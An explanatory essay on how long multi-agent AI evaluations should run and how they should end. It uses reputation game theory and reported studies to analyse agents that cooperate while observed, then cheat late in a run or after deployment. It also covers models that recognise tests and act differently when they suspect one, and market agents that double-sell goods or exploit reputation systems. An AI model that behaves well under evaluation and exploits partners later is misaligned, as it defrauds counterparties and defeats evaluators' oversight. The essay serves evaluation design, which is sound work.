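# Agents that cooperate early and exploit later, and how to set the length and ending of multi-agent evaluations

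## Why an agent may cooperate through most of a test and then defect

In a multi-agent evaluation, AI agents deal with one another while an evaluator records what they do. An AI agent is a program that acts for a user by negotiating, making offers, sending messages and confirming payments, usually with a large language model choosing each step. Developers and researchers run these tests to learn whether an agent treats its partners fairly before people rely on it. Because every test has to end, an agent can treat its partners well while a good record benefits it, then cheat them once the record no longer matters. Game theorists studied this problem long before anyone built such agents.

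Trade is a natural setting for this problem. In markets where traders rate one another, strangers rely on the ratings to decide whom to trust, and a rating restrains a seller only while the seller expects to need it. AI agents already trade real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI models bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf for one week in December 2025 and struck 186 deals. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents list goods, haggle and rate one another. They ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, copied them, and in each copy put the model under test in charge of 20 of the agents for seven more days. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and in 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals, both sides confirmed the deal even though the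 item was missing or worse than described. When the models were instructed to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33.4%.

### Two traders and ten rounds

Suppose that agents A and B trade with each other ten times. In each round A ships goods and B sends payment at the same moment, and neither can check what is coming before it has sent its own part. Each may honour the deal (cooperate) or send something worthless (defect). The points each earns in a round depend on both choices:

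| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call this game the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells who must each decide whether to confess. It is defined by the order of its four payoffs. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the temptation to defect against a cooperator (T, here 5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (R, 3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (P, 1), which exceeds the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S, 0). A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), and the same holds for B. Yet if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

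Tests of AI agents often use these numbers. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for instance, uses the same four payoffs and ten rounds.

One play of this game is a round, and a full sequence of rounds is a run. Repetition changes the incentives because B can respond to a defection in round three by defecting in round four. Over ten rounds, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 points each, while two that always defect earn 10 each. An agent that cares about its total score therefore risks losing points in later rounds if it defects early.

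### Reasoning back from the last round

If the agents know in advance that round ten is the last (an announced end), there is an argument, called backward induction, that this threat of retaliation is empty. Neither agent can punish the other after round ten, so that round is a single prisoner's dilemma and both defect. Both expect defection in round ten whatever they do in round nine, so cooperating in round nine gains them nothing and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. By this argument, two self-interested agents defect in all ten rounds and collect 10 points each.

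The induction argument works only if the agents know which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the models played with the payoffs above for 15 rounds every time, but the prompt told them only the number of the current round. This is a hidden end, meaning a last round that the evaluator has fixed but does not disclose. The paper's first version compared the models' play with the prediction of defection in every round. The second version withdrew the comparison because the induction must start from a known last round. The models cooperated at average rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through to the end, which is equally consistent with an honest agent and with a dishonest one that did not know which round was its last.

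Backward induction also assumes that each agent pursues only its own total payoff, knows that the other does too, knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an especially strange part of this assumption is that each agent must keep expecting defection in the next round even after the other has cooperated for many rounds. Slightly less certainty can change the conclusion. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small chance that one player is bound to reciprocate can be enough to sustain cooperation until near the end, because a self-interested player then gains by passing for one that reciprocates.

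### Agents that look alike for nine rounds

The evaluator's difficulty follows from this. Consider the kinds of agent that might sit in A's place:

- **A committed cooperator** cooperates with cooperative partners even when defecting would pay and nobody could punish it.
- **A late exploiter** cooperates while its good record brings future gains and defects once it does not.
- **An agent that defects from the start** defects in every round, whatever its partner does.

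Suppose B cooperates until A defects, then defects in every later round. If A defects in the first of ten rounds, it gets 5 points and then 1 point in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 14. If A waits until round nine, it gets 24 points from the first eight rounds, then 5, then 1. That total of 30 is the same as if A had never defected, because A gains 2 points in the round when it defects (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3). If A waits until round ten, it gets 27 points and then 5, for a total of 32. Against this partner, defecting beats constant cooperation only in the final round, so a late exploiter that knows which round is last will cooperate in the first nine.

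Until it defects, an agent that exploits others late in a test has the same record as a committed cooperator. Game theorists call this pooling, which means that different types of agent act alike, so an observer can't distinguish them by their behavior. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that some language models defected only in round ten, while others mostly kept cooperating and others defected throughout.

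How much should nine good rounds raise an observer's trust? Bayes's rule gives the answer. It starts from a prior, the probability that the agent is a committed cooperator before play begins, and revises it according to how likely each type was to produce the conduct observed:

probability of commitment after the record = (prior × chance that a committed cooperator produces this record) ÷ (chance of this record across all types)

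If 20 of 100 agents are committed cooperators, 50 are late exploiters and 30 always defect, the prior probability that an agent is committed is 20%. In round one, the 30 constant defectors defect and the other 70 cooperate. Of those 70, 20 are committed, so the probability that a cooperating agent is committed rises to 20/70, about 29%. It stays at 29% through the next eight rounds, because both remaining types were certain to cooperate in them.

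If half of the late exploiters had defected in round nine, 45 agents would have clean records, 20 of them committed, and the probability that an agent with a clean record is committed would be 44%. The estimate changes when the types behave differently in a round, so a long record without such a round is weak evidence. In this example, round ten fully separates the two types, because all 50 late exploiters defect in it and the 20 committed cooperators do not. A single last round would seldom be this decisive with real agents, because they make mistakes, and one that cooperates in round ten may have failed to notice that the run was ending.

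### What counts as an equilibrium when agents have beliefs

In the example, the late exploiters' plan was given. A full account has to explain the plan and the partners' beliefs together, because how long late exploiters benefit from keeping up a good record depends on what partners infer from it, and what partners should infer depends on how long late exploiters keep it up. The standard tool is sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982). It consists of a strategy and a set of beliefs for every agent, and the economist Bonanno summarises the conditions on them as sequential rationality and consistency.

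Sequential rationality requires each move in an agent's strategy to be part of the best plan for the rest of the game, given what the agent believes and how the others will play. This applies at every point in the game, including points that nobody expects to reach. It rules out promises that the agent would gain by breaking. For example, a late exploiter may announce in round one that it will cooperate in round ten, but in round ten it can get 5 points by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, so it does not keep the promise in any equilibrium.

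Consistency requires that beliefs follow, wherever possible, from the prior and the agents' actual strategies by Bayes's rule. A partner that treats nine good rounds as proof of honesty violates this condition, since the correct probability in the example is 29%. Bayes's rule can't be applied after an event that had zero probability under the strategies, because it would require dividing by zero. In such cases, beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes's rule gives when every agent makes every possible mistake with some tiny probability, as that probability shrinks to zero.

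A sequential equilibrium is a benchmark for agents that reason well and know the rules. Experiments are needed to find out whether people or language models play close to it.

### Defection inside the run and defection after it

A late exploiter can turn on its partners in two places, and an evaluator has to guard against each separately.

An agent may defect in the last rounds of the run itself. If the end is announced, these rounds form the end zone, and an evaluator who records them can see the defection, though it is still easy to miss in a summary. In a ten-round run, an agent that cheats only in the last round has the same 90% cooperation rate as a well-meaning agent that slips once at random in round four, so the evaluator needs a count for each round to tell them apart.

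The other danger is that the agent defects after the evaluation window, the stretch of its conduct that the evaluator observes. Suppose A expects to handle 1,000 more deals for users if it passes the test, and none if it fails. Cheating in round ten, the last round, would gain it 2 points but lose it thousands of points from later deals. A late exploiter that cares about those deals therefore cooperates in round ten as well and leaves a perfect record. It would defect near the end of its dealings in deployment, when the evaluator may no longer be observing it.

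This reasoning applies only to an agent that gives weight to what happens after the test and expects its conduct during the test to affect that. It is uncertain how far present models fit this description. There is more evidence on whether models can tell a test from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic of internal activity consistent with recognising a test. This activity appeared on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the analysis. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated robot control, three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning showed suspicion of a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate was 24% with suspicion and 39% without. This is a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence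 of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the right answer might be to refuse, and then carried out the hazardous instruction.

How well a model recognises a test also depends heavily on the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that models did hardly better than chance at telling its test runs on ordinary coding tasks from genuine use, although Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 could identify its scenarios about sabotaging research when asked to. Newer models have since replaced these. An agent can also exploit late without recognising a test. If it treats every deal as one that might count towards its reputation, it will behave well in both the test and early deployment, then cheat once it no longer needs the reputation.

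An agent can behave differently after release than it did in tests for reasons that involve no strategy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this difference an "evaluation gap" and attributes it partly to the fact that tests cannot cover every way a system will fail. An unexpected failure in deployment is therefore not by itself a sign that an agent is a late exploiter.

### What the evaluation is for

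The best length and ending for a multi-agent evaluation depend on its purpose. People run these evaluations for at least three purposes: to predict how agents will act in deployment, to tell types of agent apart, and to make agents behave well while someone is watching.

A test meant to predict behaviour in deployment should resemble deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier chat model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though for one form of cheating the forecast was 21 times too low. Their method regenerates a single reply, so it may miss how a model and its user adapt to each other over several turns. A forecast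 of repeated dealings between agents has to capture this adaptation, so the test should have the kind of ending and the stakes that the agents will meet in deployment. If agents in deployment can never clearly tell which deal is their last, a test with an announced end will overstate how often a late exploiter cheats.

An evaluator who wants to distinguish late exploiters from committed cooperators may need to announce when the test will end, even if that is unrealistic. The test has to include at least one round in which a late exploiter sees no further value in its good record, while a committed cooperator keeps cooperating. An announced end can provide that round if the agents believe that nothing afterwards depends on how they play it. Defection in that round helps the evaluator identify the exploiters, even if it makes average conduct in the test look worse.

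A marketplace operator may care only that agents behave well. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, found that AI agents in a simulated market exploited weaknesses in a reputation system without being prompted, and that enforcing warrants, the market's other safeguard, reduced deception. Such an operator has reason to avoid announcing a last round and to prefer a random end, where each round has a probability of being the last that the agents know. If the chance of another round is high enough, a late exploiter always has something to lose by cheating, so it cooperates in every round, as a committed cooperator does. The operator then gets honest trade but doesn't learn which traders would be honest without that incentive.

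## Calculating when such an agent would defect

When the end of a run is announced, how early a late exploiter defects depends on how many rounds are left and how likely its partners think it is that they are facing a committed cooperator. In the ten-round example, the exploiter could wait until round ten because its partner was sure to cooperate until betrayed. A partner, B, that reasons back from the last round may defect first, and the exploiter, A, may foresee this and defect even earlier. Two models from 1982 show where this unravelling stops when B is unsure what kind of agent A is. Kreps and colleagues kept the prisoner's dilemma and proved limits on the number of rounds with defection. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) derives an exact rule for a simpler game.

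### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Suppose there is a small probability d that A can play only tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in round one and then copies B's move from the previous round. Otherwise, A is free to choose its moves and tries to maximize its total score. B also tries to maximize its total score, and both agents know this about B, but B does not know which kind of A it faces. The tit-for-tat A is a committed cooperator because it cooperates with a cooperating partner even in the last round, while the free A is a potential late exploiter.

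The algebra is shorter if the payoff is 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. The temptation payoff is then a, and the payoff for cooperating with a defector is b. Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the running example and dividing by 2 turns the 5 into a = 2, the 3 into 1, the 1 into 0 and the 0 into b = −0.5. This doesn't change any agent's choices. The proof also requires a + b, which is 1.5 here, to be less than 2, so that two agents cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other than by cooperating steadily.

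Kreps and colleagues compared the lowest payoff each agent could be forced to accept with the most it could gain by defecting. They did this instead of working out the full equilibrium because play in the final rounds is very complex. Let n be the number of rounds left, including the current one, and let q be the probability B currently assigns to A being a tit-for-tat player.

1. **Exposure ends cooperation.** Once both agents know that A is free to choose, and each knows that the other knows, backward induction applies to the rest of the run. Both defect until the end and earn 0.
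2. **A free A answers defection with defection.** If B defected in the last round, a tit-for-tat player would defect now. A free A that cooperated would expose itself and earn nothing afterwards. By defecting it earns more at once and no less later.
3. **After a round in which B cooperated, B can count on at least qn + b.** B can cooperate until A defects and then defect for the rest of the run. Against a tit-for-tat player this earns n. Against a free A the worst result is a single payoff of b.
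4. **After a round in which B defected, B can count on at least q(n − 1) + 2b.** B cooperates and accepts b while A retaliates. Both kinds of A retaliate, so B's estimate q stays the same, and B is back in the position of step 3 with one round fewer.
5. **A free A can count on at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.** It can get this by playing tit-for-tat itself. B does no worse against such an imitator than against the free A's equilibrium play, so B still earns at least the amounts in steps 3 and 4. A tit-for-tat player's total is never more than a − b below its partner's, because it stops cooperating after one betrayal and resumes only when the partner has let itself be exploited in return.
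6. **Far from the end, a free A cooperates with a cooperating B.** If A defects, it gets at most a now and 0 afterwards. If A cooperates, it gets at least b now and, by step 5, at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a from the later rounds. Cooperating is better whenever q(n − 2) + 4b − a exceeds a.

Solving the last condition for n gives the result. The free A imitates tit-for-tat for certain while more than

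(2a − 4b + 2d) ÷ d

rounds remain. With the running payoffs this is 6/d + 2. If B gives A a 10% chance of being a tit-for-tat player, A imitates one for certain until 62 rounds remain. The figure is 14 rounds at a chance of 50% and 602 at a chance of 1%.

This settles A's conduct, but B might also defect early in the run, so the proof also limits how often B can do so. A retaliates, so each time B defects and then returns to cooperation, B loses at least 0.5 compared with steady cooperation. B could have secured nearly the full score for all the earlier rounds by cooperating until the last 62. Its losses from early defection must therefore be small in equilibrium, which limits it to fewer than 134 early defections. Each of these brings one act of retaliation, which makes 268 rounds at most. Together with the last 62 rounds, this means no equilibrium has more than 330 rounds in which either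 agent defects.

### Why a longer run adds cooperation but no information

That limit does not depend on the length of the run. At d = 10%, at most 330 rounds include a defection, whether the run lasts 1,000 rounds or 100,000. Kreps and colleagues also proved a tighter result for any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. In such an equilibrium, all the defection falls near the end, within the last 63 rounds for these numbers. Lengthening the run therefore adds only cooperative rounds, which raises the average cooperation rate without making either agent more trustworthy. The same pair of agents may cooperate in 97% of rounds in a 2,000-round run and 40% in a 100-round run.

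B learns nothing about A's type from the cooperative rounds. In a run of 1,000 rounds, more than 62 remain in every round up to the 938th. As long as B cooperates, both a tit-for-tat player and a free A cooperate in all of these rounds. The two types are pooling, as in the ten-round example, so the probability that A is a tit-for-tat player stays at 10% through all 938 rounds, both for B and for any evaluator who started from the same prior.

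The limits are probably much higher than the true figures, because every step assumes the worst for an agent that cooperates and the best for one that defects, and the effects of these assumptions add up. Kreps and colleagues gave an extreme example. If d = 1, B is certain that A plays tit-for-tat, and B should defect only in the last round, when A can no longer retaliate. Yet for a = 1.5 and b = −1, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, or the last nine with the running payoffs. The figure of 62 is therefore a limit on how early A would defect, not a prediction of when it will.

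The formula is of little use for short tests. In a ten-round test, it guarantees cooperation at the start only if d is above 75%. Below that, two agents might cooperate for nine rounds or for none, and either outcome would be consistent with the theorem.

Cooperation can last even when B has no doubt about A. Kreps and colleagues described a case in which A is almost certainly free to choose its moves and B almost certainly knows this, but A is not sure that B knows. A then plays tit-for-tat until near the end in the hope of deceiving B, and B acts as if deceived because B benefits too. Cooperation also survived when they added a further layer, in which A knows that B knows but B is unsure of this. Partners who trade with an agent over many rounds therefore do not necessarily believe it is honest. They may have recognized the deception from the start and continued because they benefited.

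### An exact rule for a game of trust

In much trade, one side moves first. For example, a buyer pays, and the seller then ships the goods or keeps the money. Calculating when an agent would defect is easier in such a game because only the seller can cheat.

In each round, a partner decides whether to trust A. If the partner refuses, both get 0. If the partner trusts A, A gets 1 for being honest or a for cheating, where a is 2 in the running example. A is either a committed cooperator, which is honest whenever a partner trusts it, or a late exploiter. The prior probability that A is a committed cooperator is p. Everyone sees the whole record and knows which round is last.

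The partner trusts A if the chance of honest treatment is at least t. This threshold is the partner's loss from being cheated divided by the sum of that loss and the partner's gain from an honest deal. If the loss and gain are equal, t is 0.5. If the loss is four times the gain, t is 0.8, and at nine times it is 0.9.

As before, the reasoning starts from the end.

With one round left, a late exploiter gains nothing from keeping a good reputation, so it cheats. Only a committed cooperator is honest in this round, so the partner trusts A if p is at least t.

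**With two rounds left**, if p is at least t, an exploiter that is honest now can expect the last partner to trust it. Honesty now earns it 1 and then 2, while cheating now earns 2 and then 0, so it is certain to be honest. If p is below t, exploiters cannot all be honest in equilibrium. If they were, the last partner would learn nothing from an honest deal, keep the belief p, and refuse, so the exploiter would gain nothing from its honesty. Some exploiters must therefore cheat in this round, just enough for an honest deal to raise the last partner's belief to t.

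The belief a partner needs in order to trust A is lower when more rounds are left. A partner trusts A only if the overall chance of honest treatment is at least t. By Bayes's rule, the belief after an honest deal is the belief before it divided by that chance. So if the partner was willing to trust A, one honest deal can multiply the belief by at most 1/t. The last partner needs a belief of t, the one before it needs t², the one before that needs t³, and so on.

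With n rounds left, a partner therefore trusts A if p is at least tⁿ, and a late exploiter is certain to be honest if p is at least tⁿ⁻¹. The end zone, in which it may cheat, is the last k rounds, where k is the smallest whole number for which tᵏ ≤ p.

| Prior that A is committed | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | last 7 rounds | last 21 rounds | last 44 rounds |
| 5% | last 5 rounds | last 14 rounds | last 29 rounds |
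| 20% | last 3 rounds | last 8 rounds | last 16 rounds |

More cautious partners make the end zone longer. They need stronger evidence before they trust A near the end, and only rounds in which some exploiters cheat can provide that evidence. The prior has a weaker effect. Cutting it from 5% to 1% adds 2 rounds when t is 0.5 and 15 when t is 0.9.

Each entry in the table is also the length of the shortest run in which partners trust A at all. With a prior of 5% and t at 0.8, the first partner in a ten-round run refuses, because trusting A would require a prior of at least 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. All the other partners refuse too, so A never gets an opportunity to cheat and the evaluator learns nothing about it.

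The rule does not include A's temptation, a. An exploiter can cheat successfully only once, and cheating is worth the same whenever it happens, so each honest round beforehand adds to the exploiter's total payoff. This assumes that the stakes are equal in every round and that A cares about later rounds as much as the present one. Kreps and Wilson found that the effect of reputation disappears when players discount the future heavily enough. In the trust game with a = 2, an exploiter that values each round less than half as much as the one before cheats the first partner that trusts it.

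### Inside the end zone

Take a prior of 5% and a threshold of 0.5, so that the end zone is five rounds long. With n rounds left, an exploiter whose partner trusts it is honest with probability

p(1 − tⁿ⁻¹) ÷ ((1 − p)tⁿ⁻¹),

where p is now the partner's current belief. When that belief is exactly at the threshold, the partner is indifferent between trusting and refusing. It must then trust A half of the time, since at that rate an exploiter gains as much by honesty (1 now and an even chance of 2 next time) as by cheating at once. The table follows an agent that has been honest in every deal so far.

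| Rounds left | Partner's belief that A is committed | Chance that the partner trusts A | Chance that an exploiter is honest if trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 100% | 79% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

One can read these chances as shares of a population of 1,000 agents, of whom 50 are committed and 950 are exploiters. With five rounds left, 200 exploiters cheat and 750 do not. That leaves 800 agents with a clean record, of whom 50 are committed, which gives the 6.25% in the next row. If partners kept trusting every agent with a clean record, another 400 exploiters would cheat with four rounds left, 200 with three left, 100 with two left, and the last 50 in the final round. Most exploiters that reach the end zone would therefore cheat before the final round, and an evaluator who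 checked only that round would miss them.

However, partners do not keep trusting everyone. With four rounds left, they refuse half of the agents with clean records. A refusal is permanent because the refused agent has no chance to show anything, so the belief about it stays the same while the level that the next partner requires doubles. This hurts committed cooperators as much as exploiters. Only about six of the 1,000 agents still have a partner's trust in the last round, and about three of those are committed, so wary partners will hardly ever get to make the observation that separates the types perfectly.

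*Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (Schmidt, 1994) describes the same pattern for loans. One borrower deals with eight lenders in turn. Camerer and Weigelt had earlier run this game in the laboratory, in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. A lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, −100 if it defaults and 10 for making no loan, so it should lend if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 79%. If the prior probability that the borrower prefers to repay is one-third, then under the rule a dishonest borrower is certain to repay the first three loans, and the last five rounds are the end zone. If the prior is 10%, the first lender would refuse, because it needs a prior of about 14.5%.

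### The same rule in the original model

Kreps and Wilson wrote about price wars. In their model, a firm faces a series of possible rivals. Each in turn decides whether to enter the firm's market, and the firm then either accepts the newcomer or fights it by cutting prices. A weak firm loses money by fighting, whereas a strong one prefers to fight. The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that if every rival knows the firm is weak, backward induction implies that they all enter and the firm never fights, however many rivals there are. He called this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect a firm to fight early rivals to frighten off later ones.

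In the model, a rival gains b if the firm accepts it and loses 1 − b if the firm fights, so it stays out if the chance of a fight is at least b. (This b differs from the one in the prisoner's dilemma.) Here b corresponds to t in the trust game, and fighting corresponds to honest treatment. With n rivals left, a weak firm is certain to fight if the probability that it is strong is at least bⁿ⁻¹, and a rival stays out if that probability is above bⁿ. These thresholds are the same as in the trust game. The worked examples also agree. With a prior of one in ten and b at one half, the firm's resolve becomes uncertain in the last four rounds, and the smallest k for which 0.5ᵏ is no greater than 0.1 is 4. With a prior of one in a thousand, rivals stay out while more than ten rounds remain, and the rule gives 10.

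The two games differ in what an observer sees. In one, rivals that fear a fight stay out, so for most of the run the firm does nothing and nobody can tell whether it would have fought. In the other, partners that trust A deal with it, so its record grows with every round. The record doesn't change anybody's belief before the end zone in either game.

Many equilibria are possible in principle, but Kreps and Wilson proved that, except at borderline priors, play follows this pattern whenever beliefs are plausible. By plausible, they mean that fighting never makes a firm look weaker than accepting would. The pattern is the same whether the firm meets a series of different rivals who all know its record or the same rival every time.

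Their argument about timing is useful for designing tests. If the firm meets rivals more often and for proportionately smaller stakes, the end zone has the same number of rounds but takes less time. If an agent makes one deal a day for 30 days, with a prior of 5% and t at 0.8, the end zone is the last 14 days. If it makes ten deals a day, each a tenth of the size, the end zone is the last 14 deals, which take less than a day and a half. Splitting the same trade into smaller deals therefore delays the cheating and reduces the harm, but it also delays when partners begin to learn anything.

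The neat result holds only when one side has no reputation of its own. Kreps and Wilson also studied a firm and a single recurring rival, where each is unsure how tough the other is and has reason to appear tougher than it is. They fight, both at a loss, until one gives in, and the weaker types drop out at random times. Two negotiating agents that each want a reputation for never conceding may end up in the same position. Early in such a run, they would be in open conflict rather than cooperating as players do in the trust game.

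### How much depends on the type that partners imagine

Both models produce cooperation by assuming a small chance that A is a particular kind of agent. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any result by cleverly choosing which small doubt to assume about an agent, and they remarked that nothing in game theory helps with that choice.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved that this suspicion was largely right. The result for two players covers any pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the other could force on it. For any such pair, the paper shows how to define an unusual type, with a probability as small as one likes, so that self-interested players come close to those payoffs in some equilibrium if the game is repeated enough times.

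In the simpler of their two constructions, the unusual type keeps to a fixed pattern of play as long as everyone else does, and defects for good after any departure. In a long run, a self-interested agent also keeps to the pattern, because departing would gain it little and lose it the chance of many good rounds. The pattern may be steady cooperation, or it may have A cheat B in every fourth round while B goes on cooperating. With the rescaled running payoffs, A then averages 1.25 a round and B 0.625. B puts up with the cheating because it still does better than under mutual defection. The same method can therefore explain both why an exploiter would behave well for most of a run and why it would cheat regularly from the beginning.

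The length of the end zone also depends on which type agents think their partner might be. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being an unforgiving type that cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. With n rounds left, defecting earns at most 2 in total. Cooperating earns n if the other agent is the unforgiving type and otherwise loses at most 0.5, so its expected payoff is at least 0.1n − 0.45. That exceeds 2 when 25 or more rounds remain. The figure for tit-for-tat was 62. The comparison is rough because both figures are loose upper bounds and both agents are now unsure of the other's type. The proof for the unforgiving type also covers only one equilibrium, while the proof for tit-for-tat covers them all. Even so, an evaluator cannot calculate an end zone without first deciding which type agents fear or hope their partners might be.

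Some doubts produce no cooperation. Suppose B thinks that A may enjoy mutual cooperation, meaning that A would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it. B has the ordinary payoffs, and both agents know that. In the last round B defects whatever it believes about A, because defecting always gives B a higher payoff in a single round. Even an A that enjoys mutual cooperation then does better to defect, since cooperating would earn it only b. Both agents therefore defect in the last round whatever A's reputation, so A gains nothing from a good reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Kreps and colleagues reported that this holds for any one-sided doubt about single-round payoffs. If each agent thinks that the other may enjoy cooperation, cooperation until the last few rounds is one equilibrium, but in others cooperation never starts.

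The argument does not apply to tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the last round if its partner cooperated in the round before and defects if its partner defected. B therefore has a reason to keep a good record. Changing an agent's payoffs for single rounds does not commit it to such a conditional rule. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that such changes can produce only two committed types, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and that neither has any effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A partner's best response to an unconditional cooperator is to exploit it, so nobody gains by passing for one. In the trust game, the best response to an agent that is always honest is to trust it, so that type is enough for reputation to have an effect.

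Weinstein and Yildiz showed that uncertainty about single-round payoffs can reproduce the behavior of a tit-for-tat player or any other committed type. Their construction requires a wide range of possible payoffs, elaborate beliefs, and some players who do not know their own payoffs. If the payoffs can differ only slightly from those of the prisoner's dilemma, self-interested agents defect in every round, however many rounds there are. Assuming that a player might be a tit-for-tat type therefore needs some defense when the players are people. The assumption is easier to accept for AI agents, because a developer can train or instruct an agent to reciprocate without giving it any payoff that would justify doing so.

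Other models have no fully committed type. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2019) analysed a repeated trust game in which every type of seller gains by betraying buyers, and only the size of that gain is private. Buyers' beliefs about the gain affect a patient seller's best equilibrium payoff only through the smallest gain they think possible. An evaluator who doubts that any agent is fully committed can still expect reputation to restrain some agents, but has less reason to sort them into two kinds.

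### Agents that make mistakes

In the 1982 models, agents always make the move they intend, so one act of cheating proves that A is an exploiter, and A never regains trust. Schmidt instead assumed that a random move sometimes replaces the one an agent intended, and that nobody else can tell when this has happened. A missed repayment may then be an accident, and lenders forgive it if the borrower's reputation is good enough.

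The change also undermines perfect pooling. If every dishonest borrower were certain to intend repayment in some round, lenders would treat any default in that round as an accident, and defaulting would not harm the borrower's reputation. A dishonest borrower would then do better to default. Schmidt proved that in the next-to-last round, with any chance of error, a dishonest borrower can be certain to intend repayment only when repaying leaves the final lender exactly indifferent about lending. At most other levels of trust, it must sometimes default deliberately, and these defaults pass for mistakes.

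The same reasoning applies to earlier rounds wherever lenders respond only to the borrower's current reputation. Among agents that make mistakes, a late exploiter would then have a slightly higher rate of apparent mistakes than a committed cooperator, well before the end of the run. Language models do make mistakes, so the finding that good conduct carries no information before the end zone is strictly true only of an idealised agent. With real agents, the frequency of small lapses over a long record could be informative if the evaluator knows how often an honest agent of the same ability would slip.

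## Whether people behave as the calculation predicts

In the 1982 models, players reason back from the last round without error. Economists have tested such models on people since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, students play for small sums of money against anonymous partners and know how many rounds the run will last. They then play more runs of the same length, each with a new partner, for an hour or an afternoon. A good reputation helps a player only within one run, and the experimenter can compare people's first run with their twentieth.

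### When the partner may be a program

According to Kreps and colleagues, a self-interested player cooperates because its partner might be committed to reciprocating. In 1993, Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by changing how likely such a partner was. Each subject made 200 choices in one of four conditions, which Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe:

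- Partners: 20 runs of ten rounds, with a new partner for each run.
- Strangers: 200 single rounds instead of runs, so that nobody could build a reputation.
- Computer50: the same as Partners, but with a 50% chance that the partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat.
- Computer0: the same again, with a chance of only 0.1%.

In almost every round, cooperation was highest in Computer50, followed by Partners, Computer0 and Strangers, though the gap between Partners and Computer0 could be due to chance. By the end of the session, players in each of the three conditions with ten-round runs cooperated more than 60% of the time in round one. Their cooperation rate stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the tenth. Strangers cooperated less than 30% of the time in the final ten rounds.

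As the theory predicts, people cooperated more when they could build a reputation, and more still when their partner was likely to reciprocate. But the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is. With these payoffs, the formula for tit-for-tat guarantees cooperation only while more than 23 rounds remain, even if the partner has a 50% chance of playing tit-for-tat, so it guarantees none in a ten-round game. The sample was also small, with 14 people in the Partners condition.

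### The prior that people bring with them

In their laboratory version of the lending game, Camerer and Weigelt controlled the prior by giving each borrower a small chance of having payoffs that made repayment the better choice. After many runs, play roughly matched the sequential equilibrium. Borrowers with a reason to default repaid early loans and defaulted more often as the end approached, but they repaid longer and more often than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt found that this behavior would be rational if lenders added a "homemade" prior of 17% to the controlled probability that a borrower would prefer to repay.

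Telling players the odds does not determine what they believe, and an addition of this size can greatly change the prediction. At a prior of 10%, the lenders in the earlier example refuse every loan. If they privately raise the prior to about 25%, they lend, and a dishonest borrower is certain to repay the first two loans.

A homemade prior is also a convenient way to rescue a theory, because the experimenter estimates it from the behavior it is meant to explain. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, people responded systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. No homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could account for this, and the priors Ochs and Neral estimated from their own data did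 not match the earlier estimate.

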